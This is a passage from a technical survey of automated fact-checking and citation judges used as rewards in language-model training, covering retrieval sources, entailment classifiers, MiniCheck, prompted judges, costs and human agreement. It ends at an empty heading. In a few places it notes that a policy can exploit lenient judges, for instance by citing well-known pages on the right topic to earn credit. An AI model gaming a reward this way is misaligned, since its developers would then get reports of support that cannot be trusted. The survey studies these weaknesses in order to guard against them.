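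$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H).$$

A claim that is nearly certain given $H$ has a weight close to zero. The filter then picks claims so that none entails another and their total weight is as large as possible. If an answer says that Michael Collins was a pilot, a command module pilot, and the command module pilot for Apollo 11, only the most informative claim counts. With the filter, FActScore precision was 50 per cent for the normal biographies, 36 per cent for the trivial ones and 22 per cent for the repetitive ones. Precision for GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1 per cent.

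Jiang and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with the filtered scores, so the experiment shows that CORE penalises these two kinds of text, but not that its scores are more accurate overall. The filter also relies on small entailment models, which make mistakes. It can pass a surprising claim that is useless to the person asking, such as "The lighthouse keeper owned eleven clocks", if a page backs it.

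### Where the checker looks for evidence

The simplest option is to read only the passages that the answer cites, as GopherCite's raters did. This needs no search, and it comes closest to testing verifiability, because a reader can open the same pages. But the policy then chooses its own evidence, as GopherCite did, and the checker has nothing to read for claims without a citation. The checker also has to read the citations rather than just count them. In biographies from PerplexityAI, which searches the web, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0 per cent of supported sentences and 37.6 per cent of unsupported ones.

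Wikipedia covers many subjects, and a saved copy gives every training run the same evidence. But FActScore checks claims against the article about the person, and the supporting fact may be in a different article. PerplexityAI stated that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on *Românul* confirms this, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention it, and a human annotator marked the claim as unsupported. Wikipedia also omits many minor facts, and a small lighthouse may have no article.

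Live web search reaches local history sites, news and specialist pages that Wikipedia leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use it during training, through their faster version of VeriScore. Search results can change from one day to the next, so two runs may score the same claim differently. VeriScore also uses only short snippets as evidence, and many of them don't help. When Song and colleagues had people judge the search results for 320 claims, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the last result.

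Reading full pages also did little to settle claims that the search snippets had left undecided. Song and colleagues opened the full pages for 15 such claims and could confirm only one. Two others were too vague to check. Further searching weakly contradicted one of the remaining 12 and settled none of the others.

The last option is to build a store of documents for the training questions before training starts. The checker can then search them quickly, its evidence stays the same, and developers can remove unreliable pages before training. However, in on-policy training the answers change as the policy learns. If the policy starts naming the lighthouse's designer and the store has no page about him, the claim will fail every time. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), which tested a checker on stores built from public datasets, found that the contents of the store mattered more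 than the search method.

### Not found and contradicted

All four sources leave gaps, so a checker needs a way to record that it found nothing. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient to decide, or conflicts. VeriScore's definitions are similar. A claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, and contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or if the sources disagree about it.

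Human annotators applied these definitions to the 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Nearly all of the inconclusive claims lacked evidence rather than having conflicting evidence. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into an "unsupported" category. Only about 6 per cent of the 144 claims in that category were contradicted.

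The merged category doesn't distinguish true claims with no retrieved support from false ones, so some of the unsupported claims that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues counted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers may have been true. The 6 per cent figure may not apply to such a small model, which probably makes more outright errors than the models Song and colleagues sampled. Still, VeriScore's output alone can't show how many of the unsupported claims were false. If training treats them all as errors, it discourages true claims too, as with the designer's name.

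Ignoring claims without evidence would create the opposite problem. Suppose the policy adds that the first keeper at Farrow Point had a dog called Bess. No website is likely to contradict this, so a reward that penalises only contradictions would let the policy invent such details without penalty. Keeping the verdicts separate doesn't solve this, but it lets developers penalise a missing source less than a contradiction.

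A claim's absence from a source is sometimes evidence against it. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were what they call "page-level contradictions", mostly facts that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true. One was that *Cleopatra* (1934) was among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, though neither article mentions the other. This is reason to doubt the claim, because articles about actors usually list their main films. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. An article could easily leave that out even if it were true, so its absence is much weaker evidence.

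Judging models can also confuse contradicted claims with claims that lack evidence, even when both verdicts are available. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, models chose "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A reward that heavily penalizes contradiction would then punish some claims that only lacked evidence.

### Pages that support false claims

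The claim about the lighthouse's height has the reverse problem, because it is false but a page supports it. This can happen even with a fairly reliable source. According to one Wikipedia article, the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. The article cited a news story that didn't support this, and a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed only one award. PerplexityAI repeated the error, and a checker that retrieved only the incorrect Wikipedia sentence would have accepted it.

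Pages written by language models make this harder to detect. Suppose a travel site publishes a chatbot's answer that gives the height as 31 metres, and other sites copy it. The policy may produce the same figure because it learned from similar text. VeriScore then searches for the claim in the policy's words, which favours pages that phrase it the same way. The checker could retrieve three pages that repeat the same mistake and count them as three separate sources. A better judging model wouldn't help unless it also took into account where each page came from.

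Developers can avoid some of this by limiting the search to sources they trust, but they then lose true claims that only smaller sites record. They can also require support from two independent sources, but automatic checkers would need a way to recognise copies.

### How often retrieval fails

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) examined the passages that search systems retrieved for claims in long medical answers. A passage counted as high quality only if it concerned the right entity, had the right scope, came from trustworthy content, clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and hadn't lost meaning when the software split the document into pieces. Only 14.5 per cent of the best system's passages met all five criteria, compared with 2 per cent for a system trained specifically on medical text. The best system's main difficulties were finding passages about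 the right condition and patient group, and direct evidence for or against the claim.

Fact-checking can also fail when a claim is worded differently from the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, the most common failure on a set of informal climate claims was that they shared few keywords with the scientific articles needed to check them. A policy that writes in plain language could lose reward for the same reason, so training might push it towards the vocabulary of its sources.

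*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports much better retrieval. A single search that combined keyword matching with matching by meaning found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. This isn't directly comparable with the medical result. The medical study counted good passages, and a checker may need only one good passage among several to reach the right verdict. The second study counted claims for which all the necessary evidence was retrieved, and the researchers had prepared document stores in which that evidence was easy to find. That isn't guaranteed when a policy is being trained, so the medical result is probably closer to what happens when a model answers specialist questions. Even with good retrieval, the checker was unreliable. It made 62 errors on those 228 claims, and the judging model had the complete evidence in 56 of those cases.

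## How a model judges whether a passage supports a claim

Early checkers used entailment classifiers. Researchers then trained small models specifically to check claims, and many recent checkers prompt a large general-purpose model.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and outputs a probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. A threshold turns this into a verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a claim that scores 0.97 passes and one that scores 0.04 fails. Raising the threshold blocks more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, chose thresholds that maximised

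$$\sqrt{(1-\mathrm{FPR})(1-\mathrm{FNR})},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of supported claims that the classifier rejects. A classifier that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything.

One study compared 12 automatic methods on 11 sets of human-labelled texts, including summaries, dialogue replies and claims for fact-checking. Large entailment classifiers were among the best methods. The human labels recorded whether each text was supported by its source, not whether it was true.

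TRUE also refers to an 11-billion-parameter classifier that came out of this work. It outputs 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, and the probability it assigns to 1 is the score. The public version, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, was trained on different data from the classifier in the study.

This classifier, under the name AutoAIS, became a common automatic substitute for the human standard "Attributable to Identified Sources". But Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) point out in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* that most automatic versions test the sentence without the context that the human standard requires.

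Giving the judge more text doesn't necessarily help. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) added the question and the full answer to GPT-3.5's input, but its verdicts did not improve. It sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence didn't answer the question. Rewriting the claim to make sense on its own, as SAFE and VeriScore do, avoids this problem.

Many classifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time. The usual solution is to split a long document into chunks, score each one, and keep the highest score. If $M(d_j, c)$ is the score for chunk $d_j$ and claim $c$, and $t$ is the threshold, the claim passes when

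$$\max_j M(d_j, c) > t.$$

Checkers can use the same rule for several separate passages. It has three drawbacks:

- If half of the evidence is in one chunk and half in another, neither chunk supports the claim.
- Contradictions have no effect. If one page gives the lighthouse's height as 31 metres and another as 27, the claim of 31 metres still passes.
- Each extra passage is another chance to accept a bad claim. A classifier that wrongly accepts 2 per cent of unsupported pairs would accept about 18 per cent of unsupported claims with ten passages each, if its errors were independent.

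### ALCE's citation recall and precision

ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, uses the TRUE classifier to grade citations. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's sentences whose cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence. A sentence without citations scores zero. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation counts against precision if its sentence lacks full support, or if the cited passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that passage.

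Suppose an answer states that the lighthouse dates from 1871 and is 31 metres high, and cites a page with the date, a page with the height and a page about the harbour. Together the pages entail the sentence, so its recall is 1. Without either of the first two pages, the others would no longer entail the sentence, so both citations count. The harbour page supports no part of the sentence, so its citation doesn't count and precision is 2/3.

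Joining the passages lets several pages support a sentence together, whereas taking the highest single score requires one passage to support the whole sentence. But recall is still all-or-nothing, so if the sentence also included the designer's name and no page did, its recall would drop to zero and all three citations would fail on precision.

### Small models trained to check claims

Ordinary entailment datasets mostly pair short, simple sentences, so they are poor training data for checking a model's answer against a web page. The AttrScore models, from 2023, were fine-tuned on data repurposed from question answering, fact-checking, entailment and summarisation. They label a claim attributable, contradictory or extrapolatory, which means that the passage is not enough to decide. AlignScore, also from 2023, has only 355 million parameters but was trained on 4.7 million examples of similar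 tasks. It splits a document into chunks of about 350 words, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score.

*MiniCheck* uses far less data. Its main model has 770 million parameters and learned from 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. Its designers wanted examples in which the judge has to check every fact in a claim and combine several sentences to do it. They made half of the synthetic examples by starting with a claim and writing documents to fit it:

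1. Take a claim from Wikipedia and have GPT-3.5 split it into atomic facts.
2. Have GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined.
3. Have GPT-4 write a document that includes all these sentences but doesn't state the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
4. Have GPT-4 write another document with one of the sentences left out. This document should no longer support the claim.
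5. Pair the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts.

One claim was that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The supporting document gives the stadium's original capacity as 1,500 and reports that a renovation doubled it, but never mentions 3,000. If the renovation detail is removed, the document still supports the number of migrants but no longer supports the capacity. A model that only matches topics and keywords can't tell these cases apart.

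Leaving out a sentence often did not remove the support for the claim. GPT-4 classified 53 per cent of the documents from step 4 as still supporting it, so the researchers discarded those documents.

For the other half, the researchers started with real news articles. GPT-4 summarised each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then removed sentences from the article one at a time and had GPT-4 judge which facts in the summary still had support. They also paired each summary with the other two thirds of its article.

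When three of the researchers checked 80 examples, about a fifth of the automatic labels differed from their agreed verdict. Even so, the model's average accuracy on the test set fell by about 15 points without this data.

### Large models with written instructions

A large general-purpose model can judge support without special training. The developer writes a prompt that defines support, adds the claim and the evidence, and asks for a label and usually a written reason. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to ask whether the cited page is relevant and another to ask whether it supports the claim. The judge answers each with 1 or 0 and a rationale. The support prompt tells the judge to look for the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates in the page, and to give 0 if they are contradicted, missing or impossible to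 verify.

One example of the difference between relevance and support is the claim that a Taylor series is "a finite sum of terms" used to approximate functions near a point, which cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation is relevant. But the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim. A single score for citation quality might give this claim partial credit for citing the right book, and a policy could earn that credit repeatedly by citing well-known pages on the right subject. Separate scores also show what went wrong. A relevance score of 0 means the answer cites the wrong page, while a 1 for relevance and a 0 for support means the claim goes beyond the page or contradicts it.

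The example comes from a test report in which the researchers deliberately altered about 60 per cent of the claims. In the final human-reviewed labels, 79.3 per cent of citations were relevant but only 18.4 per cent supported their claims. The prompts didn't fully separate relevance from support, because the relevance prompt also asked whether the page provides "supporting information". Six models helped produce the labels, and 263 of their 378 disagreements were about relevance, often when a page was on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

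Developers also have to choose a scale. The simplest has two levels, supported and not supported. Some three-level scales add a label for partial support, while others, such as VeriScore's, separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant.

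The table shows what each type of judge should return for the lighthouse claims if it works as designed. The classifier's scores are invented, and the prompted judge uses VeriScore's labels.

| Claim | Entailment classifier | AttrScore | MiniCheck | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Orr designed it | 0.04, fails | Extrapolatory | Unsupported | Inconclusive: no passage names a designer |
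| Completed in 1871 | 0.97, passes | Attributable | Supported | Supported: a passage gives 1871 |
| 31 metres high | 0.96, passes | Attributable | Supported | Supported: a page gives 31 metres |
| Closed in 1988 | 0.01, fails | Contradictory | Unsupported | Contradicted: a passage conflicts with this date |
| All of the first sentence (designer, date and height) | 0.30, fails | Extrapolatory | Unsupported | Inconclusive: date and height found, designer missing |

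All four judges pass the false height. Among the claims that fail, only AttrScore and the prompted judge distinguish the designer's name from the closing date, and only the prompted judge gives a reason. Developers can use these reasons to find faults in the prompt, though a written reason may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Asking for reasoning before the verdict improved the average scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' tests.

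Stricter instructions helped less. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, it wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more, similar to the effect of raising a classifier's threshold.

### Common mistakes

Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66 per cent to missed or misread details, such as names, numbers, dates and logical connections. In one case, the claim was that a man had been an important party member but "became a traitor". The evidence was only that he seemed to have been a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated the two as equivalent and accepted the claim.

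A judge can be misled when a passage shares words with a claim but doesn't support it. Hu and colleagues describe an answer that names the soundtrack of a video game and cites a passage about the game's designer. The passage mentions the game but not its music, yet judges often accepted it as support. Word order can cause a similar problem. One pair of sentences in Honovich and colleagues' data uses nearly the same words but swaps the producer and the drummer on a recording.

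A model may need to do arithmetic to check a claim about a number or date. In an example from Li and colleagues, the claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The evidence is about a possible appearance in 2026 and puts Ireland's last finals 24 years earlier. GPT-3.5 dated the absence from 1994 and rejected the claim. Li and colleagues argue that the human label is wrong because the extract can't establish the claim, but subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002.

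Models often treat a claim as fully supported when the passage supports only part of it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the passage lists him only as one of the film's stars. When GPT-4 and human annotators checked the separate facts in 200 partly supported answers, GPT-4 accepted 84 per cent of the facts and the annotators accepted 58 per cent. The GPT models also did worse when they had to combine facts from several citations, for example by following a chain from one page to another.

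A judge can also fill gaps in the evidence with information from its training. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars* from a passage that gave only the surname. The human annotators rejected it because the passage didn't establish which Pickler it meant. The model may have taken the first name from its training or from the claim itself, and one example can't show which. Developers could test for this by giving a judge passages altered to contradict well-known facts and checking whether its verdicts follow the passages.

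Using such knowledge would sometimes make a verdict more accurate, for example if the judge had learned the lighthouse's real height. But the verdict would no longer show whether a reader could confirm the claim from the source. Training could also become less reliable, because a policy and a judge that learned from similar text may make the same factual errors.

Some of the judge's disagreements with human labels arise because the judge and the annotators had different information. Li and colleagues attributed 26.8 per cent of the errors to this cause. Annotators had often read the whole web page, while the judge received only an extract.

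### Speed and cost

The training run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored about 16,000 answers. At 45 claims per answer, that takes 720,000 verdicts if the judge reads all the passages for a claim at once, and more if it reads them separately. *MiniCheck* reports the cost of running several judges on a test set of about 13,000 claims, at early-2024 prices. The last column scales those costs up to the training run, assuming passages of similar length.

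| Judge | 13,000 claims | 720,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.20 | $11 |
| MiniCheck, main model | $0.24 | $13 |
| TRUE classifier | $7.39 | $409 |
| GPT-4 | $107 | $5,900 |

Judging passages separately multiplies these costs. Checking every fact in one of FActScore's biographies against five passages takes 130 to 205 verdicts.

Speed matters too, because each policy update has to wait for its verdicts, and an update with 128 answers needs about 5,800 of them. At the speeds implied by these prices, MiniCheck would take about eight minutes on one graphics processor, or one minute on eight. The TRUE classifier would take about four hours on one. Large models accessed over the internet can judge many claims in parallel, up to the provider's limits.

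Putting several claims in one prompt also saves money. *MiniCheck* reports that having GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary together cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with similar accuracy. This works well only when the claims share the same evidence, so it saves little when the checker searches separately for each claim.

Leung and colleagues report that by 2026, prompted models had become the usual way to score answers in fields where no program can check them. They tested eight such judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5-mini cost about twice as much as the cheapest and was the most accurate on relevance. The differences on support were too small to identify a winner. The study did not test specialised models such as MiniCheck, so it doesn't show whether a small trained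 judge can still match the large ones.

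## How often automatic verdicts agree with people

Developers can test a checker by asking people to judge the same claims and counting how often the verdicts match. This agreement rate means little unless they also know how often two people agree with each other. Agreement also doesn't show that the claims are true, since a person and a checker could both correctly find that a page supports the claim that a lighthouse is 31 metres tall, even if the page is wrong.

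### Agreement and chance

Two judges who each accept most claims will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but chose claims at random. If both accept 80 per cent of claims, for example, $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

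The table shows three invented checkers, each of which agrees with a person on 80 out of 100 claims.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Only the person accepts | Only the checker accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts half the claims | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Person accepts most claims | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68% | 0.38 |
| Checker accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

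The last checker does no checking, yet its raw agreement is as high as the others'. Kappa reveals this problem, but it doesn't show whether a checker accepts too much or rejects too much, because both kinds of checker can have the same kappa.

### Comparisons from 2024

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had already judged, and the verdicts matched 72 per cent of the time. They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, siding with SAFE in 76 cases and with the annotators in 19. But the annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web, so some of the annotators' apparent mistakes probably involved claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The sample of disagreements also excludes claims that SAFE and the annotators both got wrong.

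AttributionBench tested only the judging step, with the evidence already chosen. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or not, and balanced them so that half the claims were supported. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 on supported claims and its F1 on unsupported ones. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on part of the data, averaged 77.7 on the four datasets its training examples came from and 81.9 on the other three. GPT-4, prompted to reason first, scored 73.3 and 78.9 without fine-tuning. Model size mattered surprisingly little, as a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters scored 73.8 on the first four datasets, slightly above GPT-4.

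Scores varied far more between datasets than between models. On ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions about their own fields, no model scored above 62. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 26.3 per cent of all ExpertQA claims. Half of the claims were unsupported, so its false positive rate was about 53 per cent. On AttributedQA, which has short answers to ordinary search questions, its false positive rate was 20 per cent by the same calculation.

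Li and colleagues attributed 11.2 per cent of the errors they examined to problems with the human verdict, and they doubted whether the high agreement rates reported for such datasets were reliable.

### The TREC 2024 study

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human verdicts with GPT-4o's on 45 submissions covering 36 topics. Research teams made the submissions for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was for systems that find documents and write cited answers. The questions came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers; one was about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

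Each judge read one sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. This kept the cost down, but a sentence that needed two passages could get only partial credit. People judged 22 topics from scratch, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

The table gives results for all three levels and for the stricter question of whether the passage *fully* supports the sentence. The kappas and the figures for the stricter question are calculated from the totals and percentages that Thakur and colleagues published.

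| | Pairs judged | Same label of three | Kappa | Same verdict on full support | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judged from scratch | 6,742 | 56% | 0.33 | 74% | 0.47 |
| People edited GPT-4o's label | 4,165 | 72% | 0.57 | 82% | 0.65 |

Many of the disagreements involved partial support. People working from scratch chose "no support" for 35 per cent of pairs and GPT-4o for only 18 per cent, because it often chose partial support where people chose "no support". The errors were more even on whether a pair had full support. GPT-4o chose full support for about 27 per cent of the pairs that people had rated lower, and a lower rating for about 25 per cent of the pairs that people had rated as fully supported.

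The higher figure for edited labels may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. People could accept GPT-4o's label with no effort, but had to find a reason to change it. They still overruled its clearest mistakes. The share of pairs that GPT-4o marked as fully supported and people marked as unsupported was 5.9 per cent when people labelled from scratch and 6.3 per cent when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Most of the extra agreement was on full and partial support, where a judge could more easily be persuaded to accept either label.

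There are other explanations. The two groups of topics were different, and nobody judged the same pairs both ways. The label may have led some people to reread a passage they had skimmed, which would improve their verdicts. A developer who wants to know how accurate GPT-4o is should therefore use the figures from people who had not seen its answer.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person re-judge 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. For pairs from the first condition, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51 per cent of the time and the original judge's 31 per cent. For the edited pairs, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent. The kappas with GPT-4o were 0.29 and 0.27, against −0.03 and 0.07 with the original judges. These kappas are low partly because the sample contained only disagreements, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

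The result is some evidence that GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the people did. For example, one sentence stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the human judge marked the sentence as unsupported, while GPT-4o marked it as fully supported. People also accepted a few sentences that their passages didn't support, perhaps because they already knew the facts. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a long sentence or giving a sentence partial credit because the passage was on the same theme.

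But only one person re-judged the disputed pairs, and that person's standard differed from those of GPT-4o and the original judges. The re-judge marked half the pairs as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked about half as partly supported and the original judges marked 47 per cent as unsupported. A different re-judge might have sided with the original judges.

A second model could not replace a third person in judging the disputed pairs. Llama-3.1-405B had kappas of 0.60 and 0.46 with GPT-4o on these pairs, but negative kappas with the original judges. Both models tended to choose partial support, so their agreement could come from a shared bias.

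Across all the answers, people and GPT-4o ranked the 45 submissions in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79. That agreement is useful for a benchmark, but a reward has to rank a few answers to the same question, and the scores for individual answers varied much more.

### Newer judges

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges from 2025 and 2026. The judges' kappas with the final labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 on support and from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance. Only about 115 of the 624 pairs of claims and citations were supported, so a judge that rejected every pair would have agreed with the support labels 82 per cent of the time.

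False negative rates ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, but the judges at the two extremes had almost the same kappa. We can calculate how many errors of each kind they made from their published scores.

| Judge | Kappa | Supported pairs rejected (of 115) | Unsupported pairs accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 54 | 12 |

These two judges would produce very different rewards. About 43 per cent of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted were bad, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the good ones. The direction of a judge's errors matters more once a policy trains on its verdicts, because the policy can learn to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

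Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is strictness, since the judges rejected between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of the claims that the researchers had deliberately altered. But the researchers altered only about 60 per cent of the claims, and 82 per cent of the pairs lacked support, so at least a fifth of the pairs lacked support without any alteration. The high rejection rates don't cover those pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's 71 wrong acceptances suggest that some judges are also too lenient.

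The labels also favour the judges somewhat, because two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the six models that helped produce the labels. When the six models agreed, the human reviewer was in much the same position as the TREC judges who saw GPT-4o's label first.

The six models did worse on disputed cases. They disagreed about support on 115 pairs (not the same 115 as the supported ones), and the reviewer decided each of them. Individual models matched the reviewer's decision between 43 and 67 per cent of the time, which is not far from chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on support overall, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook it on the pairs where the six models had disagreed about relevance or support.

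All 624 pairs came from a single report that the researchers had filled with errors. It covered 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, but in one writing style and with an unusually low rate of support. Ordinary answers would contain more good citations and probably fewer blatant mistakes.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had models cite whole blocks. They used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, to judge the citations, and compared its verdicts on 200 statements with their own labels, which they wrote without a model's help. While labelling, they didn't know which model had written a statement or what the block-size setting was, but they could see how long the cited blocks were.

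The judge's combined score for relevance and support matched the researchers' exactly 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. For support alone, kappa was 0.64, and it was lower for longer blocks.

| Size of cited block | Same verdict on support | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 sentences | 86% | 0.71 |
| 4–8 sentences | 83% | 0.64 |
| 16–32 sentences | 79% | 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues describe the judge as stable across block sizes because exact agreement on the combined score stayed near 80 per cent. The kappas for support look less stable, but the decline could be chance, since the 200 statements are spread over three rows. The human labels may also have become less reliable, as the researchers recall that with the longest blocks, finding the relevant part "became the work itself". Whatever the cause, a developer whose policy cites whole pages shouldn't assume that a judge tested on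 single sentences will do as well on them.

### A good score on one dataset may not carry over

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scoring methods on the four datasets that AttributionBench uses for training, and on a fifth called HAGRID. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain a low score.

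The table compares an ordinary entailment classifier, BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, and MiniCheck.

| Dataset | Entailment classifier | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
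| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment classifier was the best of the eight methods on AttributedQA but no better than guessing on LFQA. Letting it read twice as much text didn't help. Long answers alone can't be the cause, because the classifier was also the best method on HAGRID, whose answers are long too. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, so the classifier may have failed on LFQA because the evidence was long. Ding and colleagues could not separate the effect of evidence length from other differences between the datasets.

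They also tested choosing the method with the best average on the datasets already at hand. They left out each of the four AttributionBench datasets in turn, chose the best method on the other three, and applied it to the one left out. On average, the chosen method scored 0.172 below the best available method. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced that gap to 0.044. MiniCheck was rarely the best, but its score never collapsed as the classifier's did on LFQA.

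A prompted large model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier across the four datasets, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92. On ExpertQA it beat all eight methods, the best of which reached 0.62. It cost about a hundred times as much and did not always give the same verdict twice. It also returned no usable score for 15 per cent of the claims, which its results exclude. A developer using it in training would have to decide what reward to give when a verdict is missing.

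In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 claims, 40 from each dataset. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.83) much more than with the human labels (about 0.47). They matched the human labels on 93 and 88 per cent of AttributedQA claims respectively, but on only 58 and 63 per cent of ExpertQA claims, close to GPT-4's result on the full ExpertQA test in 2024. Forty claims is a small sample, but on specialist questions the newer models don't seem to agree with the human labels much more than GPT-4 did two years earlier.

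When two models agree with each other but not with the human labels, they may share the same blind spots. The labels may also be wrong, or people may have seen evidence that the models didn't get, as Li and colleagues found in their error analysis. Adding a third model can't show which explanation is right, so people with the right expertise would have to re-judge the claims from the same passages.

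### How often people agree with each other

People agree well with each other when the question is narrow. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), one annotator judged 900 short answers from three small models, and a second independently judged 300 of them. Both had reference answers and could search for more evidence if those didn't settle the matter. The two reached a kappa of 0.81. None of the automatic methods tested agreed nearly as well with the first annotator.

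Claims from long answers are harder to judge. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label whether 200 claims from the FActScore data were factual. The students agreed with each other on 73 per cent of the claims. GPT-5-nano, a small model, agreed with one student on 76.5 per cent and with the other on 77 per cent.

The researchers take this as support for using the model as a judge, since it performs on a par with a person. With 200 claims, a gap of four points could easily be chance, so the results support no stronger claim than that. Matching a person is also a weak test here, because the students often disagreed with each other. If each had marked 60 per cent of the claims as factual, their kappa would have been 0.44. One person's labels are therefore a poor standard, and a checker that agrees with them as often as another person does may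 still be wrong about many claims.

The TREC study allows a rough estimate of how often two people would agree about support in long answers. People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56 per cent of the pairs judged from scratch, and an extra judge sided with the original person on 31 per cent of the disputed ones. If the extra judge had also accepted every label on which the other two agreed, which nobody tested, the two people would have matched on about 70 per cent of all pairs, and the extra judge and GPT-4o on about 78 per cent. Both figures are upper limits. A second person might therefore have matched the original person on fewer than 70 per cent of pairs, so 70 per cent is a fairer comparison for GPT-4o's 56 per cent than a perfect score.

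Careful instructions and a two-level label should raise these figures, because much of the disagreement in TREC was over partial support. Some disagreement will remain, because whether "fell out of favour with the regime" supports "became a traitor" depends on how much inference a reader allows.

### Support and truth

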